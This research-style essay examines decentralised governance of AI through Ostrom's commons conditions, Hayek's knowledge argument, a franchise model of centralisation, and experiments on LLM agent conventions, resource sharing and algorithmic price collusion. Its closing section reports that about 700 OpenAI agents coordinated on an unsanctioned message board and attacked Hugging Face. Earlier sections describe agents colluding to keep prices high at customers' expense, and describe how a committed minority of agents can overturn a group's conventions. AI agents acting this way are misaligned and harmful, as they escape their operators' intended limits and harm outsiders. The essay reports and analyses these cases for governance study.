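The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who governed themselves without a central authority over everything they did. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) covers fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is no longer available to others. Ostrom found communities that had managed such resources, sometimes for centuries, with neither private owners nor state control, though many scholars thought one or the other was necessary. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The fishers of Alanya, whom Assadi mentions, were another of her cases. By comparing successes with failures, she identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet.

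| Ostrom's condition | In a shared fishery or pasture | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Only licensed boats may fish | Possible for large data centres, not for published models |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Winter feed limits the number of cows | Often possible, since a school and a bank can have different rules |
| Users help make the rules | Fishers agree on the lottery | Rare, since most users have no say in how companies train models |
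| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Each fisher can see who is in the wrong spot | Difficult, because outsiders can't see what a company is training |
| Penalties that start small | A small fine first, exclusion later | Suitable for minor breaches, useless after a catastrophe |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A local water court | Uncommon, and ordinary courts are slow |
| Governments let users make their own rules | The state accepts village rules | Varies by country |
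| Local bodies work within larger ones | Canal groups belong to a river association | Common within countries, weak between them |

Unlike a pasture, an AI model doesn't wear out when more people use it. The shared resource is more like safety or public trust, which one careless developer can damage for everyone. The conditions fit some uses of AI much better than others. Ten hospitals that buy a diagnostic model together can compare error rates and expel a member that breaks the rules. The companies that train the most capable models are few and easy to identify, but they can't readily check on each other. Anonymous users of an open-weight model meet almost none of the conditions.

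Size is another problem. Each of Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people who lived in a single country and relied heavily on a shared resource. Rules for AI would have to cover billions of people, and states that may be preparing for war with each other.

For larger problems, she recommended polycentric governance, in which authorities of different sizes do different jobs. Her research on American police forces found that small departments generally patrolled at least as well as large ones, while larger units had advantages in running services such as crime laboratories. By analogy, a school could decide how its pupils use AI, while a national or international body could test AI models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

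In 2010 she applied the same idea to climate change. Cihon and colleagues summarise the case for it by saying that action can begin at several scales, and that places can try different policies and learn from one another. Societies can evolve this way while keeping common rules. Cihon and colleagues question whether the idea would work for AI, because a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power and expertise, and can choose to deal only with the institutions that suit them.

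### One global AI institution or several

Cihon and colleagues compare the two options using the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. A central body has more power and can prevent contradictions. For example, the treaty that phased out CFCs encouraged companies to replace them with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. One institution is also cheaper to deal with, as a small country may be able to send experts to one set of meetings but not to ten.

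Central bodies can be slow to agree. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. A later round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. Delay is especially likely when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

Any treaty also has to balance wide membership against strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Several smaller AI agreements might let a country accept common testing standards even if it refused limits on weapons.

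Having several institutions lets countries and campaigners choose where to negotiate, which can have good or bad results. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body, although poorer countries objected. But when talks on landmines stalled, campaigners took the issue to a new forum and got a treaty banning the mines. Separate institutions can also gradually join up, as trade agreements did before the World Trade Organization (WTO), although that took decades.

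Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the number of institutions, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest regular renegotiation, or rules that expire unless members renew them. Meanwhile, they would monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps in the rules. This advice is reasonable if there is time to correct the problems that monitoring finds, but it would help little against a danger that first became obvious when it killed people.

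### Moving authority up and down

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want authority to move between central and local bodies as conditions change. They compare today's debate to the one between Thomas Jefferson, who wanted power close to local communities, and Alexander Hamilton, who thought the United States would break apart without a strong centre. James Madison's constitution combined central and local power and let each restrain the other.

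Their scheme treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person. An AI system counts as an actor if others have to adapt to it, respond to its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector might qualify if its warnings lead the bank to freeze accounts. People can limit AI by refusing to use it, states by banning or nationalising it, and businesses by restricting what their models do.

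Public bodies would watch for dangerous shifts in power and respond when agreed warning signs appeared. If AI advanced so quickly that local regulators started competing to have the weakest rules, a central body could take over for a while. If that body became rigid, authority would return to local bodies. Because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a set date and that independent boards be able to revoke permission for them earlier.

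It is hard to say who should decide when to centralise. If the central body decides, it can keep finding reasons to hold on to its power, and if every local body has to agree, help may come too late. An independent court could decide, provided it acted quickly and the other bodies obeyed it. Calling AI an actor also makes it less clear who is responsible. The fraud detector belongs to a bank, and a customer with a frozen account needs to know which person at the bank can unfreeze it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave the question of liability to later work.

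### Who would enforce the common rules

All these schemes need someone to enforce the rules, but it doesn't have to be a world government. If a member of the WTO breaks the rules, the organisation can authorise the injured country to raise tariffs on the offender's goods, so the members do the enforcing. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching WTO rules. But at the end of 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. This kind of enforcement depends heavily on the continued support of the strongest members.

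Bostrom would say that this proves his point. But he also counts a strong enough treaty as a singleton. The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether to have global enforcement than about how much it should cover and how many separate bodies someone would have to capture to abuse it. A treaty limited to the most dangerous models, with inspectors from rival countries, would leave far less to capture than a world government would.

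### Whether courts and parliaments can keep up

Common rules are also useless if institutions can't apply them in time. Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, had already described such a failure in a speculative scenario, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In it, lawsuits written with AI overwhelm the courts, agencies lose track of the economy, and people turn to private arbitrators and guarded private cities. To see how the courts could fall behind, suppose a court can hear 10,000 cases a year, and AI makes suing so cheap that people file 15,000. After four years, 20,000 cases are waiting, which is two years' work for the court.

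Hammond's real example is ride-hailing. In New York, taxis fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of what a public commission had done. The city acted late, but it regained some control by capping the number of ride-hailing vehicles and setting minimum pay for drivers. It helped that the cars were on the city's own streets, whereas an AI agent running on a server abroad would be harder to regulate.

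Courts and agencies could use AI too. If AI let the court in the example hear 15,000 cases a year, the backlog would stop growing. Some of the slowness is peculiar to the United States, and in Hammond's scenario other countries reform their civil services sooner. A single authority is not necessarily quick either. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Many centres cause delay when all of them have to agree, but they can save time when one can act alone and the others can copy it.

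### Recovering without the power to strike

Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that factory employment made democracy more likely because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Early in the twentieth century, democracies responded to organised workers with social security and collective bargaining. This history raises a harder problem for Goldstein and Salib's comparison with Marx, since his forecast may have failed partly because workers could stop production. If AI takes over that production, the next recovery would have to happen without pressure from workers.

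People might find other ways to apply pressure. Bullock and colleagues note that some writers credit the internet and social media with making the Arab Spring protests possible. In Egypt in 2011, protesters who had organised partly online forced President Mubarak from office. But the outcome also depended on human soldiers, as it had in Moscow in 1991. The army had announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and two years later it took power itself.

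Goldstein and Salib have a better reply, which draws on a book by Acemoglu and Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break that promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to take back. On this account, the vote was meant to protect people after they had lost their leverage. Taking it away still requires broad consent or a coup, so the reply is strongest for a country that writes limits on automated force into its constitution while it still needs human soldiers.

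## Does AI remove the need for local knowledge?

Many of the arguments so far for dispersing power are about preventing abuse, since one authority is easier to capture than fifty. Friedrich Hayek argued that even an honest and kind central authority could not know enough to decide well, because people far away from it hold most of the useful knowledge in an economy. If AI can collect and use that knowledge, dispersing decisions may still protect people from a tyrant, but it might no longer be the more efficient way to run an economy.

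### What a planner doesn't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper has to know which ships have room this week and who has something to send.

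Some local knowledge goes out of date before anyone could report it, and some is tacit, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. A central office would mostly receive statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry's figures might show 1,000 tonnes of flour in a province without showing that half of it lies beyond a flooded road.

Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know how scarce things have become elsewhere, and prices show this, as in Hayek's example of tin. Hayek thought the whole problem came from constant change, because if nothing changed, planners could work out one good plan and keep to it.

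Hayek was answering economists who thought a socialist government could plan production. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that it couldn't, because factories and machines have no real market price if nobody can own and trade them. Without those prices, a planner can't tell which way of making something costs least. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek objected that they assumed the board would have the facts it needed.

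Computers revived the idea of central planning. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for Soviet planning, but the authorities refused to fund it. Chile's socialist government began a similar project with telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup ended it. The poor record of Soviet planning is good evidence against planning with paper and telephones, but much weaker evidence about planning with modern computers.

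Hayek's argument has been so useful because people can accept it whatever their politics. A company director who cares only about profit has the same reason to delegate decisions to branch managers as a minister has to delegate. Acemoglu (2023) notes that opponents of regulation have relied on Hayek's argument for decades.

### A café chain with two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model to show when AI would favour central control. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a franchise. Either the managers or headquarters can own the cafés. Everyone can work to make the business more valuable. For example, a manager can learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat and find good suppliers.

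No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list beforehand everything that will be worth learning. Each person decides how hard to work based on how much of the result they will keep. Their share depends on ownership, since a manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone. The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which they could have joined.

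The coordination multiplier, λ, is the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by its value when headquarters directs only hers. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could still get if she ran her café without headquarters.

Suppose an extra week of learning about the neighbourhood is worth 600 to a partnership of headquarters, one manager and her café. The manager's share is the sum of three amounts: a sixth of that 600, half of what the week would be worth if she worked alone, and a third of what it is worth when all three parties work together. The last amount is the same whoever owns the cafés, so we can leave it out when comparing ownership arrangements.

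If she owns her café, the rest of her reward is 100 + 300α. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but her partnership with headquarters now has the use of both cafés, so she gets 100λ. Central ownership gives her more reason to make the effort when

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total. That is Proposition 1.

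| α | Reward if she owns her café | Reward if headquarters owns both | Central ownership produces more if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100λ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 100λ | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100λ | 2.5 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If α is 0.5 and λ is 2, the manager gets 200 under central ownership and 250 as an owner, so she would work less hard under central ownership. But headquarters might then do so much more itself, for instance on the brand, that central ownership would still be better.

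### When headquarters learns what the manager knows

The condition assumes that headquarters could run a café without its manager. Suppose instead that a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager has. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with just one manager, the other café adds nothing, because nobody there knows how to run it. The manager's reward under central ownership therefore falls from 100λ to 100, while as an owner she would get 130 if α is 0.1. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership produces more. This result is Proposition 2, which expresses Hayek's argument in the model.

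AI could reverse the result by recording what the manager knows. A system that combines till receipts, local events and her messages to suppliers might detect that students buy iced coffee during exams and that one bakery always delivers late. Headquarters could then own this knowledge along with the café, and Proposition 1 would apply again. With α at 0.1 and λ at 2, the manager's reward under central ownership rises from 100 to 200, which is more than the 130 she gets if she owns the café.

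Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that AI makes written records easier to use, learns skills by observing experienced workers, and finds patterns that no person could. They think Walmart's systems can now spot the half-empty journeys and surplus stock that Hayek expected only local people to notice.

Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

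λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.1, λ has to exceed about 5.5 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only about 1.1 if it can handle all 100. Better AI raises K, so a fairly small gain from coordination could be enough. This version makes the strong assumption that coordination multiplies value by the same amount whether it covers two cafés or 100.

The model shows what would have to be true for AI to favour headquarters, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real business. Cafés in different towns may gain little from joint direction beyond cheaper coffee beans. In a chain of two cafés with α at 0.1, λ has to exceed 1.3. If λ were 1.2, the condition would fail even with perfect records, and the answer would depend on how much more headquarters did as the owner.

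Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. The law may require a human decision-maker, or people may want one, as they might in court. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

Sharing local knowledge can increase the total surplus while leaving the person who held that knowledge worse off. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, imagine a wholesaler that learns everything a retailer knows about local customers. Their joint surplus rises from 300 to 400, but the retailer's share falls from 150 to zero, because the wholesaler now needs to pay only for the retailer's time. A café manager who expected this would have a good reason to keep what she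 knew out of the system. Hayek noted that local knowledge is often useful only with the active cooperation of the person who has it.

### What the growth of large firms can show

If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their clearest evidence about managers predates today's AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock and how much of it.

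They also report that the four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

Mergers have also made firms larger. The share of private-equity buyouts that added one company to another rose from 43% in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. But decisions can stay local even in a concentrated industry, since a company with 4,000 shops could let every manager choose the stock. The two retail cases show decisions moving to headquarters, but not how common this was. They also show that companies could centralise decisions decades before language models existed, so AI would be speeding up an old trend.

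Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model failed to make a profit and made some absurdly bad choices, but it was a 2025 model, so this is weak evidence about what later ones can do. They also suggest a better test, which is whether firms that adopt AI later centralise their decisions.

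### Knowledge that moves away from headquarters

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the chapter, points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, much of what the local manager does is already in the manual, while the skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. AI could give the manager that skill, so she could forecast demand and plan her stock without paying a franchise for help.

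In the model's terms, AI would then raise α. If α rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.3 to 2.5, and a chain with a λ of 2 would no longer meet the condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge could move in this direction, but say that headquarters would still have the advantage where λ is high and α is low. That is true in their model, but Goldfarb argues that AI may not leave α low.

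Their model also rules out the two managers working together without headquarters. They defend central hubs partly because 100 cafés need only 100 links to a centre, but 9,900 to deal with each other directly if each direction is counted separately. AI agents might make those direct links easy to manage. Goldfarb adds that platforms such as Shopify already help small sellers with payments and logistics while leaving business decisions to them. A platform can still change its fees and rules, so the sellers are less independent than they may seem.

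Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and says that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect otherwise. He also doubts that a model of one organisation can support sweeping conclusions about socialism. If it could, he says, his own argument would support a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism" just as well.

Newer evidence on start-ups mostly favours Goldfarb. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others founded at about the same time in the same industry. The AI firms were 25% smaller, with about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers and hierarchies half a level flatter. *AI-Native Firms* reports that investors valued both groups about equally. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the 25% figure comes from companies backed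 by the start-up investor Y Combinator, but the difference was 12% in a broader sample.

AI may also increase the number of new firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that, after ChatGPT's release, new small firms increased more in areas that already had a lot of AI activity than in other areas of the same city, while new large firms declined there. UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) describes research which found that investors put smaller sums into more start-ups. One of the researchers said the result was more firms but not more jobs.

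This is evidence against the prediction that firms will be larger, at least for new firms and if size is measured by number of staff. It is weaker evidence about who makes the decisions, because a firm with few managers might give its engineers more freedom, or its founder might use AI to direct them all personally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also think centralisation may not increase steadily, since small firms can do well when innovation is rapid.

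The evidence on established organisations is also incomplete. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,764 organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. (OpenAI, which sells it, employs or pays all of the researchers.) People at all levels used ChatGPT, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. That fits Goldfarb's picture of AI spreading beyond headquarters, but message counts don't measure who makes the decisions. A junior employee may be using it to draft a report for a director who decides. Among US public companies, adopters were larger and more valuable than non-adopters.

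*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that once an organisation has centralised its decisions around AI, better systems and more data will centralise them further, and most workers, except those who manage the AI, will lose autonomy. The paper leaves these predictions for others to test. They could be right even if AI also helps people start businesses. A chain might take decisions away from its café managers while some of those managers leave to open their own cafés. To test the predictions, researchers could study a chain that introduces AI in some branches before others, and record who sets prices and orders stock in each.

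### Information that people reveal by choosing

Goldstein and Salib say that markets both aggregate information and elicit it. A market aggregates information by combining what many people know into a price, and computers can help with that. It elicits information by getting people to reveal things they couldn't have explained. A customer may not know what a quiet café is worth to her until she has to decide whether to pay 50 cents more for coffee there.

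They also cite Hayek's later, stronger view, from 1968, that this information may not exist until someone faces a price and chooses. If so, a planner could read every message and record every purchase and still lack the information, because nobody has made the choice yet. In rejecting what he calls AI socialism, Acemoglu makes the related point that Hayek was concerned with how an economy adapts to change, which involves creating information as well as processing it.

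The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway and people bought it. This is a good example of knowledge gained by trying something, but Morita was a top executive at a large company, and he overruled his colleagues. The case supports letting many companies take such risks, not giving branch managers more freedom.

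A state that owned every café could still offer different drinks at different prices and watch what people bought, much as Lange proposed. That would reveal a lot about customers but less about what an oven is worth, because nobody would be bidding for ovens with their own money. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that companies can plan internally only because markets outside them generate prices. Walmart can compare the cost of running its own lorries with what haulage firms charge, but it couldn't do so if it owned every haulage firm and lorry maker.

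Goldstein and Salib also argue that when markets work properly, a planner could not reallocate existing resources to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. They accept that markets sometimes fail. Their argument doesn't answer Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model assumes that the managers can't write complete contracts with each other or with headquarters. This is a kind of market failure, and ownership matters in the model only because of it.

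### Whether AI can learn tacit knowledge

The Cosmos Institute and Davidson also claim that AI can't acquire some kinds of knowledge. Cosmos imagines a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She notices his posture and the rhythm of his speech, but couldn't list everything that makes her suspicious. She also knows the town, and her reputation will suffer if she is wrong.

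This claim is risky because similar ones have failed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", thought that no theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill, but some cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a narrower task than understanding people. One reader of its essay answered that predictions that AI will succeed at one thing but falter at another "have not had a great decade". Davidson's version is hard to test because he defines knowledge as something people discover through purposeful action, so anything AI has counts only as information.

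Cosmos argues more convincingly that someone has to decide what to record. A bank that keeps the loan figures but not the handshake can't train a system on the handshake. It could install cameras, but they would cost money, and customers might behave differently or go to another bank. Local knowledge is therefore hard but possible to collect, and how much of it stays local will depend partly on how much recording people accept.

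Some AI developers share Hayek's view. DBx (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the AI company Thinking Machines, which says that trying to gather knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning.

### One planner or a few very large ones

The objections to planning a whole economy are strong. A single planner would lose the prices that come from separate owners bidding against each other, and no outsider would be free to try an idea the planner had rejected. The planner would also have enormous power. Acemoglu points out that Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's grain in the early 1930s to take it from people who then starved.

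These objections are much weaker against an economy that is far more centralised than today's but not fully planned. Another reader of the Cosmos essay argued that AI could make society less like an ant colony and more like a human body, which is much more centralised even though nobody plans every action of its cells. A third reader thought a state with sensors and language models could do ten times as much planning as now, and a lot of damage, without trying to run everything.

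If five chains replaced 10,000 independent café owners, the chains would still buy ovens in a market and customers could still choose between chains, so prices would still draw out and combine information. Hayek called this sort of arrangement, in which organised industries do the planning, monopoly. He described it as a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it.

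The five chains might test more ideas than the independent owners did, and measure the results better, but only five headquarters would decide which ideas to test. If each independently had an 80% chance of rejecting a good but odd idea, the chance that all five rejected it would be about 33%. If they all asked the same AI model for advice, that chance could be close to 80%. With 10,000 separate owners, someone would almost certainly try the idea, unless most of them relied on that model too. Social evolution needs this kind of variation, so losing it would be harmful even if the five chains ran their cafés more efficiently.

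How much variation survives depends on whether a manager with a rejected idea can leave and try it herself. AI that does the work of a purchasing department would help her, unless its supplier charges so much that she can't compete. Acemoglu worries that a large share of humanity could get its information from one model, so he wants regulation to protect decentralisation. People have often used Hayek's argument against regulation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that rules on moving data between companies could help new competitors. A law that let a departing manager take a copy of her café's sales records, without customers' names, would raise α without making AI less capable.

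## Can people and AI agents keep order without a central authority?

Hayek thought that order could form among people who never meet if someone enforced general rules. Since 2024, researchers have tested groups of AI agents that have no leader and usually no enforcer. The agents easily settle on common habits. They have been much worse at sharing scarce resources, and some of their most effective cooperation has harmed people outside the group.

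### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents would settle on a convention (an arbitrary practice that everyone shares) without a coordinator. In their naming game, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent sees only its own last five encounters. The instructions don't mention a wider group, so no agent is trying to get everyone to agree.

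The groups agreed on a letter anyway, whichever of the four tested models they ran on (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama). Each agent tends to repeat what worked with earlier partners, so a letter with a small lead gets chosen more often and soon takes over. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

Groups settled on some letters more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q and M about equally often. But after two failures in a row, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This difference was enough to tilt whole groups towards M. A regulator that tested one bank's lending agent on its own could miss a preference that appears only after many banks' agents have dealt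 with each other.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with socially loaded pairs of words. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups with little computation. With 24 agents, groups based on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" and groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. A group could also reverse its members' preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

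Chance also mattered less in larger groups. In a small group, early luck could decide which word won. Above a threshold that ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Social evolution could lose variation this way without central control. Agents split into a thousand separate communities might keep different customs, while the same agents in one large community would probably all adopt the same one.

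The agents' training data may also have included this experiment. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025 that nobody could tell whether such results came from a model repeating studies in its training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked into this with twelve small open-weight models, ten of which formed conventions. In five of them, the agents agreed from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list, which suggests that they weren't negotiating. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, those five still reached agreement but needed 75 to 129 encounters, so some negotiation took place then, though the copies of a model also started with a shared preference that made agreement easier. Flint Ashery and her co-authors had shuffled their list from the start.

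Outside the laboratory, agents will often run on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games that mixed models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to the convention that is most common in their memory. If this also happens outside the game, fifty agencies with different suppliers could drift towards the habits of the most capable model without anyone ordering them to.

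### How many agents it takes to overturn a norm

A committed minority can deliberately change a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had already settled on one letter, then introduced agents that always chose the other. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest switched. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on simulated groups of 10,000 agents, some of which had many more contacts than others.

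| Group | Share of committed agents needed |
|---|---|
| People in a laboratory experiment | About 25% |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues, four models | 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter |
| Bin Tareaf, nine small models | 20% to 40% in seven models, more than he tested in two |
| Passaro and colleagues, agents placed at random | 16% (median) |
| The same network, best-connected agents | 3% (median) |
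| The same network, least-connected agents | 35% (median) |

The lowest figure, 2%, is about one agent in a group of 48. The highest is 16 agents out of 24, which is a majority. Much of this range comes from the conventions themselves, because groups gave up a letter much more readily when they favoured it only weakly. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed agents.

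An attacker would also need far fewer agents if they held the best-connected positions. In a group of 10,000, about 300 would be enough, compared with about 1,600 in random positions. Whoever controls the best-connected agents therefore has far more influence than anyone else, even though the network has no central authority. The pattern of contacts can also change which convention wins. With GPT-4o, very large groups always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but equally large groups settled on "he" when each agent had only four contacts. Passaro and colleagues used older models and choices between just two words, so their percentages may not apply to newer systems.

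A low threshold can help a society change harmful customs, since small groups of campaigners have often started reforms. But campaigners have to win people over one at a time, whereas a company could create thousands of committed agents in an afternoon.

### Sharing a lake

An agent gives up nothing by agreeing on a letter, but to share a resource it has to take less than it could. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of the same AI model catch fish from one lake. The lake can hold at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and discuss it. If each takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month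 they empty the lake.

The researchers tried 15 models on this problem and on equivalent ones about grazing and river pollution. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most models never did. Among the four most successful models, removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by 22%.

Adding one sentence to the agents' memory made the resource last four months longer on average. The sentence described what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. Piatti and colleagues see this as a test of the moral idea of asking "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the sustainable amount as a number, so it may have helped partly because the agents didn't have to calculate it.

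The researchers also added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. GPT-4o groups then survived the year in only 33% of runs, although in one run the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The game met one of Ostrom's conditions automatically by showing everyone's catch, but the agents had no way to fine or expel a cheat, so they could only use persuasion.

Later experiments let AI agents punish each other, with mixed results. In a well-known experiment with people, players contributed more to a common pool when they could pay to punish each other. Bin Tareaf found that contributions fell instead in four of the nine small models that he could compare, and fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models trained to reason avoided the cost of punishing others and more often lived off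 other players' contributions.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents wrote their own rules for the lake as short computer programs and voted on them. The rules could impose penalties, move resources between members or expel someone. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Longer reasoning and a stocked treasury at the start both helped somewhat. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that an elected leader can improve a group's discussions, though electing one would be a small step back towards central authority.

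Newer models are therefore not reliably better at governing themselves. Piatti and colleagues found that models did better if they could work out the effects of overfishing, so more capable models had an advantage. But a model that reasons well may see that it gains by leaving enforcement to others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, citing experiments in which capable models failed even when they gave up nothing by coordinating.

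### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who agree to keep prices high are running a cartel, which competition law generally forbids. Pricing software can also keep prices high without any agreement, as Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed by simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers each used a simple learning program that tried out prices and tracked which were profitable. The programs could see past prices but could not message each other, and nobody told them to cooperate.

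After hundreds of thousands of rounds, both programs charged well above the competitive price and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. For example, if two shops would each earn 100 by competing and 150 as a cartel, 80% of the extra profit would bring each shop's earnings to 140. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

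This order works well for the sellers, who can monitor each other and punish cheating with quick, temporary penalties, much as in the fishing villages Ostrom admired. But the customers pay for it and have no say. Banning agreements among sellers doesn't help customers much, because these sellers haven't made one.

Calvano's programs needed so many rounds to reach high prices that a real shop might never have seen it happen. Language models start with much more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

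Assad, Clark and colleagues also found some evidence in a real market, German petrol stations. Margins rose after stations apparently adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software and had to infer it from sudden changes in how they set prices.

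### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Agents also cooperated at outsiders' expense in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

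Many of the other 500 or so agents were probably inactive at the height of the attack, rather than refusing to join it. The vast majority of agents using the board at that time took part. The LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

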